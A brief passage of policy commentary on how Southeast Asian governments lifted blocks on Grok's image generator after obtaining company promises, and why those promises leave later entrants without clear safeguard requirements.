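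The risk of delay is greater in Southeast Asia, where governments obtained promises from one company and then lifted their blocks. Those promises do not bind the next company that offers an image generator there. That company can study what happened to Grok, but it cannot learn from the blocks which safeguards it must have before launch.
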